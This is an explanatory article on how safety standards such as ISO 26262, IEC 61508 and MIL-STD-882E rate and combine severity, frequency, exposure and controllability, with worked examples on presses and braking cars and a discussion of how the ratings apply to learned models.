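# Severity, frequency, exposure and controllability in safety risk assessment, and their use on learned models

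## What a safety risk assessment rates

A safety risk assessment is a structured judgement about how a product could hurt people and which of those dangers need action. Engineers carry one out for presses, cars, infusion pumps and weapons, preferably while the design can still change. They list the ways harm could occur and rate each for severity (how bad the harm would be) and frequency (how often the event causing it would occur). Many safety standards refine the frequency rating with two more ratings, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often, or for what share of operating time, people are in a situation where the event could hurt them. Controllability is the chance that somebody can still prevent the harm once the event has begun.

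Engineers developed the scheme for machines whose parts wear out and break. They now also use it for products that contain learned models, which are components whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some of the ratings are easier to apply to these products than others, so it helps to define exactly what each one measures.

### From hazard to harm

A cutting press drives a blade down through sheets of leather. The operator lays a sheet in place and steps on a pedal to lower the blade. Now and then a sheet lies crooked, and the operator reaches under the blade to straighten it.

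The blade is a hazard, a potential source of harm, whether or not anyone is near it. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, as when the operator puts a hand under the blade. Usually the operator takes the hand out unharmed. Harm also requires an event, here an unintended stroke of the blade. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic international standard for machine design, better known as ISO 12100, gives several causes of an unintended start, including a failure in the control system, a touch on the start control at the wrong moment, and the return of power after an interruption. Even then, the operator may pull the hand away in time. If not, the harm is the loss of fingers.

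The four ratings describe different points on this chain. Exposure is how often, and for how long, the operator's hand is under the blade. Frequency is how often the blade descends when it should not. Controllability is the operator's chance of getting the hand out in time, and severity is how badly the blade injures the fingers.

Assessors do better when they write down the whole chain of events leading to harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), an unaltered adoption of ISO's practical guide to machinery risk assessment, recommends an entry such as "fingers crushed by down-stroke of press when adjusting work-piece" over "crushing". With the longer entry, the assessor knows whose exposure to estimate and which event to count, while "crushing" alone is too vague to be given a frequency.

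The term "hazardous event" has different meanings in different industries. In machinery, it is any event that can cause harm. In the car industry, it is a hazard combined with a situation in which it can lead to harm, such as a car braking fully without cause in dense motorway traffic. An engineer counting hazardous events on a press may therefore count every unintended stroke, or only those that occur with a hand under the blade. The second count already includes exposure, so multiplying it by exposure would count exposure twice.

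Some harm occurs without a sudden event. The press is also loud, and an operator who works beside it for years may lose hearing. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide treats such cases separately because the probability of harm depends on the total dose over time, which can come from several sources. That probability depends almost entirely on exposure, and there is no single moment at which the operator could have avoided the harm.

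### The definition of risk

The reference definition treats risk as a combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. This definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which the two main international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. ISO 12100 and Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, use the same wording.

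The probability in this definition is the probability of harm, not the probability that the machine misbehaves. A note to the definition specifies that it includes exposure to a hazardous situation, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. ISO 12100 has a heading for each of these elements under "Probability of occurrence of harm", according to a correspondence table from ISO (2010).

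Neither document fixes the arithmetic. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls the probability "a function of" its three elements and stops there. The simplest function is a product. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator's hand is under the blade for 5% of working time, that the press makes one unintended stroke in 10,000 hours, and that operators pull clear in half of the cases where it matters. The expected rate of injury is then

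0.05 × (1/10,000 per hour) × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or one injury in 400,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, a workshop with one press would wait two centuries for it on average. A manufacturer with a thousand presses in use should expect five a year.

The multiplication is valid only if the hand's presence and the unintended stroke are independent. If operators tend to put their weight on the pedal when they lean in, unintended strokes cluster when a hand is there, and the product is much too low. Good figures are also scarce, and ISO 12100 notes that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate. Most standards therefore sort each element into a few classes and combine the classes with a matrix, a graph or a table.

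Definitions of harm also vary. Guide 51 includes damage to property and the environment, while ISO 12100 covers only physical injury and damage to health. The British product regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), uses a broader definition than either, which includes mental and social harm, economic loss, and failure to deliver a benefit. A severity rating means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on.

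### The same ideas under different names

The four ratings have different names in different industries, and some standards merge two of them or omit one. The table compares ISO 12100 with four other standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical and electronic systems. Its risk graph is a decision tree that leads from the ratings to a required level of protection. ISO 26262 covers electronic systems in road vehicles, MIL-STD-882E is the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, and ISO 14971 covers medical devices.

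| Standard | Severity | Frequency | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Severity of harm | Occurrence of a hazardous event | Exposure of persons to the hazard | Possibilities of avoiding or limiting harm |
| IEC 61508 (risk graph) | Consequence, C | Probability of the unwanted occurrence, W | Frequency of, and exposure time in, the hazardous zone, F | Possibility of avoiding the hazardous event, P |
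| ISO 26262 | Severity, S | No rating | Probability of exposure, E | Controllability, C |
| MIL-STD-882E (hardware) | Severity | Within the probability of the mishap | Within the probability of the mishap | Within the probability of the mishap |
| ISO 14971 | Severity | Within P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises | Within P1 | Within P2, the probability that the situation leads to harm |

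The letters used for these parameters are easy to misread. In the IEC 61508 risk graph, "F" rates exposure, meaning how often and how long people are in the danger zone. The frequency of the event, which readers might expect "F" to mean, is "W". For machinery, Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, gives "F (Frequency) or E (Exposure)" as alternative labels for one parameter, the frequency and duration of people's presence. "C" stands for consequence in one standard and controllability in another, so a high C can mean either that the harm would be severe or that the hazard would be hard to control.

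The ISO 26262 row has a gap because the standard does not rate the probability of the mishap itself. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), which compared the standard with five others for the US road safety regulator, found that it rates severity, exposure and controllability instead. Car engineers ask how bad unintended braking would be if it occurred, but do not rate how often it will occur. The resulting class then determines how hard they must work to keep it rare.

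For hardware, MIL-STD-882E instead uses one probability for the whole chain of events. The standard defines a mishap as an event that results in death, injury or loss, so the probability of a mishap already includes exposure and any chance of escape. For software, according to Van Eikema Hommes, assessors combine severity with a "software control category" rather than a probability. The category rates how much autonomy and authority the software has.

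### Where the scheme came from

Part of the variety is inherited from older standards and methods. The US Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882 in 1969, and the older techniques for tracing failures through a system date from about the same period or a little before. Van Eikema Hommes points out that most engineered systems were then mechanical and that random hardware failures were the main cause of safety problems. ISO and IEC published the first edition of Guide 51 in 1990. ISO's machinery standard (1999) took its definition of harm from that edition and still counted damage to property. Its replacement, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), narrowed the definition to harm to people and already had the three elements of probability under almost their current headings. ISO 12100 absorbed it in 2010 without technical change. The car standard, ISO 26262, was first published in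 November 2011 and is adapted from IEC 61508. The vocabulary is still changing. A second edition of ISO 12100 is in draft, and its foreword, reproduced by the Italian technical site Certifico, lists changes to the terms and definitions. The German standards body DIN issued the draft as *Safety of machinery* (2026), which was open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

### What the ratings are for

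A machine has many hazards and a design team has limited time, so one use of the ratings is to decide which hazards to deal with first. For example, the blade of the press comes before its sharp edges. This use does not require much precision. The Bureau of Indian Standards guide says that the benefit comes more from the discipline of the process than from the accuracy of the results, and that different teams will not always reach the same detailed results for similar situations.

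That tolerance is harder to defend when a rating sets how rigorous development must be. Under ISO 26262, engineers use severity, exposure and controllability to derive an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). They assign this level to a safety goal, such as preventing unintended full braking, and it determines how demanding the design, testing and review must be. Two teams that disagree by one class about controllability may do quite different amounts of work on the same car.

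Engineers also use the ratings to judge the risk that remains after they add protection. ISO 12100 describes a loop in which they estimate the risk, decide whether it needs reducing, add a protective measure, check whether the measure has created new hazards, and estimate again. On the press, different measures act on different ratings. A fixed guard keeps hands out, which lowers exposure. A two-hand control lowers exposure for the operator, but not for a colleague who reaches in from the side. A slower blade leaves more time to pull clear, and a better control circuit makes unintended strokes rarer. Reliable feeding equipment also lowers exposure, because an operator with fewer jams to clear reaches in less often.

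The risk left over is called the residual risk, and it is never zero. ISO/IEC Guide 51 therefore defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Measuring the press cannot determine that level. ISO 12100 also warns designers not to presume that a machine has a low risk because it has had few accidents or none.

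### Learned models, and hazards with nothing broken

To build a pedestrian detector for a car, engineers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the marks well enough. The result is called a learned model. Engineers don't write a rule for what a pedestrian looks like at any point in this process, and they can't look one up in the finished component.

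Safety engineers distinguish random from systematic failures. A random failure comes from wear or chance in hardware. Nobody can predict which relay in the press will stick after years of use, but a manufacturer who has tested thousands of relays can state a failure rate per hour. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If the control program of the press resumes an interrupted stroke when the power returns, every press of that type will do so whenever a power cut interrupts a stroke.

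Software belongs to the second kind. It "does not have random failures like hardware", as Van Eikema Hommes puts it, and most accidents involving software trace back to flawed requirements that the code correctly implemented. ISO 12100 notes that its concept of failure, the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, does not apply to items that consist only of software. A program does not wear out, and neither does a learned model once training has ended. Some models, including most text generators, draw their outputs partly at random, so the same input may not produce the same mistake twice, but this randomness is part of the design rather than a result of wear.

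A system can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. Van Eikema Hommes gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Because the forward radar has a limited field of view, the system may not slow the car enough on a tightly curved motorway exit ramp, and the car may hit the vehicle in front even though the radar has not failed. Learned models add many more cases of this kind. A detector trained on few foggy images may miss a pedestrian in fog even when its hardware and software are working correctly. Fog is then a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that leads to hazardous behaviour in a system with no broken part.

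Whether an assessment catches such a case depends partly on how its standard defines a hazard. ISO 26262 ties hazards to malfunctioning behaviour, meaning failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Van Eikema Hommes objects that this may leave out unsafe interactions in which every component performs its intended function. She considers the MIL-STD-882E definition broader, since it includes any real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. The objection is stronger for a learned model than for the radar. The engineers intended the detector to find pedestrians, but no document states what it should output for each possible image, so it is debatable whether a miss in fog departs from the intent. The car industry has since published a separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for hazards that arise without a fault.

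The ratings are harder to place on the chain in the foggy road example. With the press, an engineer can estimate exposure and frequency separately, because exposure depends on the operator's habits and frequency on the control circuit. With the detector, fog helps cause the dangerous behaviour, missing a pedestrian, and also makes the pedestrian hard for the driver to see. The same fog therefore affects the ratings for exposure to fog, the frequency of missed pedestrians and the driver's chance of braking in time.

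## How the ratings are combined into one risk level

A car's emergency braking may rely on a learned object detector that occasionally reports an obstacle when the motorway ahead is clear. The car then brakes fully, and the driver behind has a second or two to react. A safety team can rate how bad the injuries would be, how often the car is in traffic where sudden braking is dangerous, and how likely the drivers are to avoid a crash. The team then has to combine those ratings into one result that can be used to decide how much work to put into reducing the risk, or whether the risk is acceptable.

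Standards combine the ratings in several ways. MIL-STD-882E uses a matrix, IEC 61508 and the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 use risk graphs, ISO 26262 uses a lookup table, and ISO 21448 includes a formula that multiplies a rate by several probabilities. The sections below apply each method to the braking car, using hypothetical figures. Some of these standards do not apply to cars, but a single example makes the methods easier to compare.

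### The matrix in MIL-STD-882E

Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, the team rates the mishap that a hazard could cause on severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), and on probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Level F is reserved for hazards that no longer exist, so training, warnings and protective equipment cannot lower a mishap's probability to F. The team combines the two ratings into a risk assessment code, such as 2D, and uses the matrix to find the risk level for that code.

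| Severity of the mishap | A, frequent | B, probable | C, occasional | D, remote | E, improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 2, critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| 3, marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 4, negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The standard has a separate matrix for software, so this example treats the car as a whole. Suppose a crash could leave somebody with a permanent partial disability, which makes the severity critical (2). Suppose also that the chance of such an injury over one car's life is 1.2 in 10,000. This probability is remote (D), the level for mishaps that are unlikely but possible in the life of an item. The code is therefore 2D, and the risk is medium. If the team decides that the crash could also kill somebody, the code becomes 1D and the risk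 becomes serious.

Each probability level also has a second description, meant for a whole fleet, which gives a different answer. A million such cars would cause about 120 of these injuries. For a fleet, remote means "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur", which hardly fits 120 injuries. The probable level, described as "will occur frequently", fits better and leads to code 2B, a high risk. A level's two descriptions roughly agree for equipment that an army buys by the hundred, but for a mass-produced car the team has to choose one and record the choice. The standard requires programmes to document any numerical definitions of probability they use.

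The risk level determines who may accept the risk. A separate Pentagon instruction names the authorities, and a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Programmes must use the standard matrix unless they get formal approval for a tailored one. Some sites relabel the levels. In a supplement for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test site, the Air Force labels the standard's serious risks medium in the site's own matrix and requires the site commander to approve high ones. The current version of the standard, listed as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends the 2012 edition.

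### Risk graphs

In a risk graph, the team chooses a branch at each fork, and the end of the path gives the level of protection the design needs.

ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, has the simplest version, with three ratings of two options each. The injury is slight (S1) or serious (S2), exposure is rare (F1) or frequent (F2), and avoiding the harm is possible (P1) or scarcely possible (P2). The result is a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest). For all eight combinations, the level starts at a and rises by two for a serious injury, by one for frequent exposure and by one if avoiding the harm is scarcely possible.

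The braking car gets the worse rating at every branch of the graph, so its level is e, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure of the control function in ten million hours. If the driver behind could usually avoid the crash, the level would drop to d. If only the severity changed, from serious injuries to slight ones, the level would drop from e to c, because severity counts twice as much as each of the other ratings. Since 2015 the standard has also let designers lower the level by one when they can show that the hazardous event is improbable.

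The graph in IEC 61508-5 has more branches and a fourth rating, W, which is the probability of the unwanted occurrence. Consequence, exposure and avoidance determine the row, and W determines which of three columns applies. Each step down in W lowers the required safety integrity level (SIL) by one. For functions that operate continuously, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level divides that limit by ten.

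W is how often the unwanted event would happen without the protection. Suppose the developers of the braking car plan a check that cancels the braking unless a radar confirms the obstacle. W is then how often the car would brake without cause without this check, and the resulting SIL applies to the check. A detector with more false alarms therefore needs a more dependable check. The graph in the standard is only an illustration, and companies have to calibrate it to the risk they consider tolerable.

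### The ASIL table

ISO 26262 combines ratings for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the table below from the standard's first edition. QM (quality management) means that ISO 26262 adds no requirements to a carmaker's ordinary quality processes.

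| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

An easy way to remember the table is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. This rule reproduces all 36 cells, of which half are QM and only one is D. Each rating also has a zero class, and an event with a zero in any rating needs no ASIL.

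Suppose the team gives the braking car S2 because severe injuries are likely but deaths are not, E4 because the car meets dense motorway traffic on almost every drive, and C3 because many drivers behind would fail to stop in time. The sum is 9, so the safety goal of preventing unintended full braking gets ASIL C. Changing any one rating by one class moves the result by one level, so S3 would raise it to ASIL D and C2 would lower it to ASIL B. If the braking were dangerous only in a situation that drivers meet a few times a year, exposure would be E2 and the level would fall to ASIL A.

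The ASIL affects the budget because the testing recommendations are stronger at higher levels. For software units, the 2011 edition recommends a back-to-back comparison between the design model and the code at ASIL A and B, and highly recommends it at C and D. It highly recommends fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors, only at D. Khastgir and colleagues point out that the car industry always prefers lower levels because they cost less, and that this bias can make the ratings inconsistent.

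### Why the table leaves out the failure rate

The ASIL of the braking car would be the same whether the detector caused false braking once in a thousand hours or once in a million. Although risk is supposed to combine severity with the probability of harm, the ASIL leaves out the failure rate because it sets how thoroughly the developers must prevent the failure. If they could lower the ASIL by predicting that the failure will be rare, they would have to do less of the work that makes it rare.

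Another reason is that the team rates the hazardous events before it writes the safety concept, when there is usually no finished design whose failure rate anyone could measure. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the risk assessment, covers this concept phase. Software flaws are also systematic, so they have no natural rate per hour. Random hardware failures do get a target rate later. At ASIL C, another part of the standard suggests fewer than one violation of the safety goal in ten million hours.

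The approach works less well when the failure rate is the main uncertainty. A learned detector can falsely report an obstacle under certain bridges even if its developers follow every required process step. The 2018 text excludes a system's nominal performance, so if the resulting false braking counts as a performance limit, the team has to use ISO 21448.

### Multiplying a rate by probabilities

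ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), has no counterpart to the ASIL. In the initial evaluation, the team only checks whether severity or controllability is zero. If neither is, the team must set an acceptance criterion, which is a limit on the remaining risk. The team doesn't consider exposure at this stage. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) consider this a step back from the ASIL classification and find no explanation for it. They also note that the standard doesn't require anyone to quantify risk.

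For teams that do want numbers, an annex to the standard gives an example calculation:

A_H = R_HB × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

A_H is the acceptable rate of a given harm. R_HB is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, here false full braking. The other three terms are the chances that the car is then in a situation where the braking can cause harm, that nobody controls the event, and that the harm reaches the given severity.

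Suppose the car brakes falsely once in 100,000 hours. In 30% of those cases another vehicle is close behind, in 10% of these the drivers fail to avoid a collision, and 5% of the collisions cause a severe injury. The expected rate is

10⁻⁵ per hour × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour,

or one in about 67 million hours. Over a car's life of 8,000 driving hours, this gives the 1.2 in 10,000 used for the matrix above.

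The same change can affect the product and the ASIL level by different amounts. The border between C2 and C3 is at the point where 90% of drivers can avoid the harm. A 10% chance of failing to avoid it is exactly on that border, so the C3 rating above is the cautious choice. If the chance were 9%, the injury rate would fall by only a tenth, but controllability would clearly be C2 and the level would drop from ASIL C to B. If the chance were 30%, the injury rate would triple, but the level would stay at C.

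In practice, teams use the formula in reverse. They fix the acceptable rate of harm and solve for the rate of hazardous behaviour. If the limit is 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, the car may brake falsely at most

10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour,

or once in 150,000 hours. The detector in the example brakes falsely one and a half times as often as that.

This limit also determines how much testing the team needs. If false braking occurs at random with a constant rate R, the chance of seeing none in τ hours is e^(−Rτ). For a confidence level α, the team needs τ = −ln(1 − α)/R hours without false braking. At 95% confidence, this is about 450,000 hours. Showing directly that the system meets the limit on severe injuries would take about 300 million hours without a severe injury. The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities, so an error in any of them carries over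 directly into the result.

Putze and colleagues find three faults in the calculation. One is that the formula leaves out conditions that each probability depends on. For example, the chance that a collision causes a severe injury can depend on the situation, how the car behaved, and the fact that nobody controlled the event.

Another fault is that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour in one kind of situation, although several can lead to the same harm. Suppose the figures above describe false braking under bridges, and the detector also reacts to spray from lorries. Spray causes false braking only a fifth as often (2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour), but it does so in wet traffic, where a vehicle is close behind in 80% of cases and the drivers fail to avoid a collision in 30% of those. If 5% of collisions again cause severe injury, spray contributes 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour,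 more than the bridges do. The total is 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and a team that counted only the braking under bridges would miss most of it.

The last fault is assuming that field data can supply the probabilities regardless of the system. An automated car influences the situations it meets. Putze and colleagues give the examples of a system that can drive only while following another vehicle and one whose route planner prefers motorways. Either will spend more time behind lorries than an average car does. A figure taken from human drivers may therefore be wrong for an automated car, even when it describes something external, such as traffic.

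They propose a sum in place of the single product. For each combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H, the team multiplies four probabilities and then adds up the results:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The sum is an upper limit because it counts an injury twice when two combinations occur together. This limit holds only if the list of combinations is complete, since the sum leaves out the risk from any triggering condition that nobody has thought of. Completeness is the hardest requirement to meet with a learned detector, because the detector contains no rules that engineers could use to identify which images will cause false braking.

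### The case against adding classes

The numbers in S1, S2 and S3 rank injuries by severity but don't measure how much worse one class is than another. If the committee had numbered the classes 1, 2 and 5, the order would be the same but the sums would be different. Adding or multiplying these numbers therefore has no meaning in itself, which critics consider a basic flaw of risk scoring.

The best-known critique of risk matrices, the tables that convert frequency and severity ratings into priorities, is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). Cox analyzed their mathematical properties and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent hazards tend to be mild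 and rare ones severe, which is common in safety work, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones. Cox also argued that the categories cannot be used to divide money effectively between countermeasures, and that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

The MIL-STD-882E matrix shows how such a reversal happens. The example probability limits in an appendix to the standard put the border between remote and occasional at one in a thousand. The critical severity category covers losses from $1 million to $10 million.

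- A hazard that would cost $9 million, with a probability of 0.0009, has an expected loss of $8,100. Its code is 2D, a medium risk.
- A hazard that would cost $1.1 million, with a probability of 0.0011, has an expected loss of $1,210. Its code is 2C, a serious risk.

The matrix ranks the smaller risk higher because it lies just above a border and the larger one lies just below it. The cells are also very wide. With the same example limits, expected losses within code 2D range from $1 to almost $10,000. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a similar case from Cox's paper, in which an earlier edition of the military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

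Defenders of these tables can reply that nobody is doing arithmetic. A committee agreed on what should follow from each combination of classes and wrote the answer in the cell, they can say, and the sum rule for ASILs is a way to remember those answers. The history of the military standard fits this view. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012), a conference presentation on the new edition, lists the removal of the old risk values from 1 to 20 and the introduction of codes such as 1A and 3C, which people are less likely to use in calculations.

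The ASIL table also has some quantitative basis. The controllability classes correspond to failure chances of up to 1%, up to 10% and more than 10%, so each step is roughly a factor of ten. If every step in every rating multiplied the risk by about the same factor, adding class numbers would be like adding logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the risks. Exposure fits this pattern loosely. Nobody can check whether severity fits, because it has no agreed unit.

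The reply is sound when a table sets requirements for one hazardous event at a time. The braking car's ASIL, for example, doesn't depend on whether its risk is larger than that of a steering fault. The reply is much weaker when a manager uses the levels to decide which hazards to deal with first, because Cox showed that matrices can rank hazards wrongly. Agreeing on a rule doesn't make its rankings correct. It also doesn't stop different people from putting the same hazard in different cells, which was Cox's last point.

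### How far raters agree

Khastgir and colleagues tested this in a workshop with twelve people experienced in automotive safety assessments. Eight were specialists who had taken part in committee discussions on ISO 26262. The participants assessed a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals. Three groups of four rated the same two hazardous events in four 25-minute rounds. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds but kept the moderators in place. Before the third round, they handed out rules for deriving severity and controllability from quantities such as speed, distance and time to collision.

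| Round | Rules provided | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In the second round, one group saw no need for any ISO 26262 requirements, while the other two called for ASIL C. Disagreement about controllability at first grew after the rules were introduced, which Khastgir and colleagues attribute to differing interpretations of the rules. In the last round, all three groups gave the unintended braking ASIL A, but this agreement was partly a coincidence. Two groups rated its severity S1 and the third rated it S2. Under the sum rule, the third group can only have reached the same ASIL by choosing a lower class for exposure or controllability.

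The experiment was small and had no comparison group that continued without rules, so the agreement in the last round could have come from the rules or from an hour of discussing the same two events. The task was also unusually hard because the controllability classes assume a driver, and the pod had none. Still, experienced people using the official table disagreed by up to three levels.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of ratings. It is a benchmark that tests whether language models can do this kind of assessment. Its 3,000 cases come from industrial projects and all involve one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it should not. The cases differ in road, weather, speed and traffic. Two safety engineers reviewed each case independently. They agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

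This figure is far better than the workshop results, but the conditions were easier. The reviewers had trained together on the definitions and on difficult cases, and they were checking existing ratings, while the workshop groups had to produce their own. The contrast suggests that raters can agree closely when they share training and rate a narrow range of cases, but it does not show that two companies would independently give the same car the same ASIL.

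Wu and colleagues gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, structured descriptions of 1,000 test cases. They tested each model with two sets of instructions, making 18 configurations. Both sets included the same three solved examples, and one also told the model to write out its reasoning first. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that assigns the ratings with a few fixed rules, such as S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

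The scores below are macro-F1 values. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct with the share of the class's true cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Rating | Best language model | Fixed rules | Configurations that the fixed rules beat |
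|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The models were much better at naming the people at risk than at rating the danger to them, and they did worst at rating controllability. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h when a vulnerable road user crossed 33 metres ahead. The experts rated this E4, S3 and C1, which gives ASIL B. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but rated controllability C3, which gives ASIL D. According to Wu and colleagues, it seems to have based this rating on how bad a collision would be, without accounting for the distance available for braking.

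That error would cost a carmaker money, but errors in the other direction are more dangerous because they remove requirements. With solved examples alone, the models wrongly assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that needed an ASIL. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. For cases the experts rated ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Newer models may do better, but a carmaker that used one of these nine without expert review would have dropped the ISO 26262 requirements for many of the highest-risk hazards.

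## Severity of the harm

A severity rating measures only how bad the harm would be if the hazardous event occurred. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian and the car hits her at 50 km/h. Her injuries are the same whether such misses happen every week or once in a century. If a team lowers the severity rating because such misses are rare, it counts their rarity twice, since the frequency rating already covers it.

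### Two severity scales

ISO 26262 rates only injuries to people. An annex suggests one way to choose the severity class, based on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (beyond treatment).

| Class | Description | Rule suggested in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | At most a 10% chance of any injury, or damage that has nothing to do with safety |
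| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 1 to 6, if neither S2 nor S3 applies |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of AIS 3 to 6, if S3 does not apply |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than a 10% chance of AIS 5 or 6 |

Under this rule, S3 means that more than one such event in ten would cause a critical injury or worse, not that somebody will probably die. The rule can also give a different class from the one chosen using the descriptions. The braking car got S2 because severe injuries seemed likely, but the rate calculation assumed a severe injury in only 5% of collisions. The annex rule would make that S1, which lowers the ASIL from C to B. The wording may change, since ISO lists the 2018 edition of this part as due for revision.

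MIL-STD-882E sorts mishaps into severity categories, with category 1 the worst. Each row of its severity table lists the consequences for one category, and any one of them is enough to put a mishap in that category.

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
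| 3, marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4, negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

The two scales can rate the same injury differently. AIS grades injuries mainly by their threat to life, so losing two fingers in a press would probably be S1 on the car scale. The military scale rates the same injury as critical because it is a permanent partial disability.

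The military table also ranks different kinds of harm on one scale, which ISO 26262 avoids by leaving out financial and environmental harm. A death and a $10 million loss share the top row. The category only helps decide who must accept the risk, so this doesn't value a life at $10 million. But if a lethal hazard and a merely expensive one have the same code, and a programme can afford to fix only one, the code gives it no basis for choosing between them.

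### What severity does not measure

The size of a model's error is a poor guide to severity. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two predicted positions for a truck ahead of a car that are equally wrong by the usual measures. One places the truck too far away and leaves its near side uncovered, so the car may brake too late. The other places it too close, so the car brakes early. A detector that labels a bus as a lorry is also plainly wrong, but the mistake matters less because the car brakes for either.

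The ISO 26262 severity class also does not depend on how many people are harmed. The definition refers to harm to "one or more individuals", so a crash is S3 whether it kills one driver or everyone on a coach. MIL-STD-882E specifies a number of people only for its critical category, which includes the hospitalization of at least three people, and not for the catastrophic category above it.

Severity also shouldn't be rated by the worst outcome anyone can imagine, because almost any event can kill with enough bad luck. For example, a slow windscreen wiper could keep a driver from seeing a child. A team that rates hazards this way puts nearly all of them in the top class and can no longer tell them apart.

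### Worst credible or expected harm

The usual remedy is to rate the worst *credible* outcome. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (MIL-STD-882C, 1993) defined severity by the "worst credible mishap" that a hazard could cause. An optional appendix to the next edition, *MIL-STD-882D* (2000), changed the phrase to the "most reasonable credible mishap", but that edition gave no test for what is reasonable. The 2012 definition drops both phrases and refers to the magnitude of a mishap's potential consequences.

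The choice can change the result. Suppose the chance that a driverless forklift strikes a worker during its service life is 2 in 1,000. 1% of strikes kill the worker, 20% cause a permanent partial disability, and the rest keep the worker off work for a few days. The table uses the MIL-STD-882E matrix and its example probability limits.

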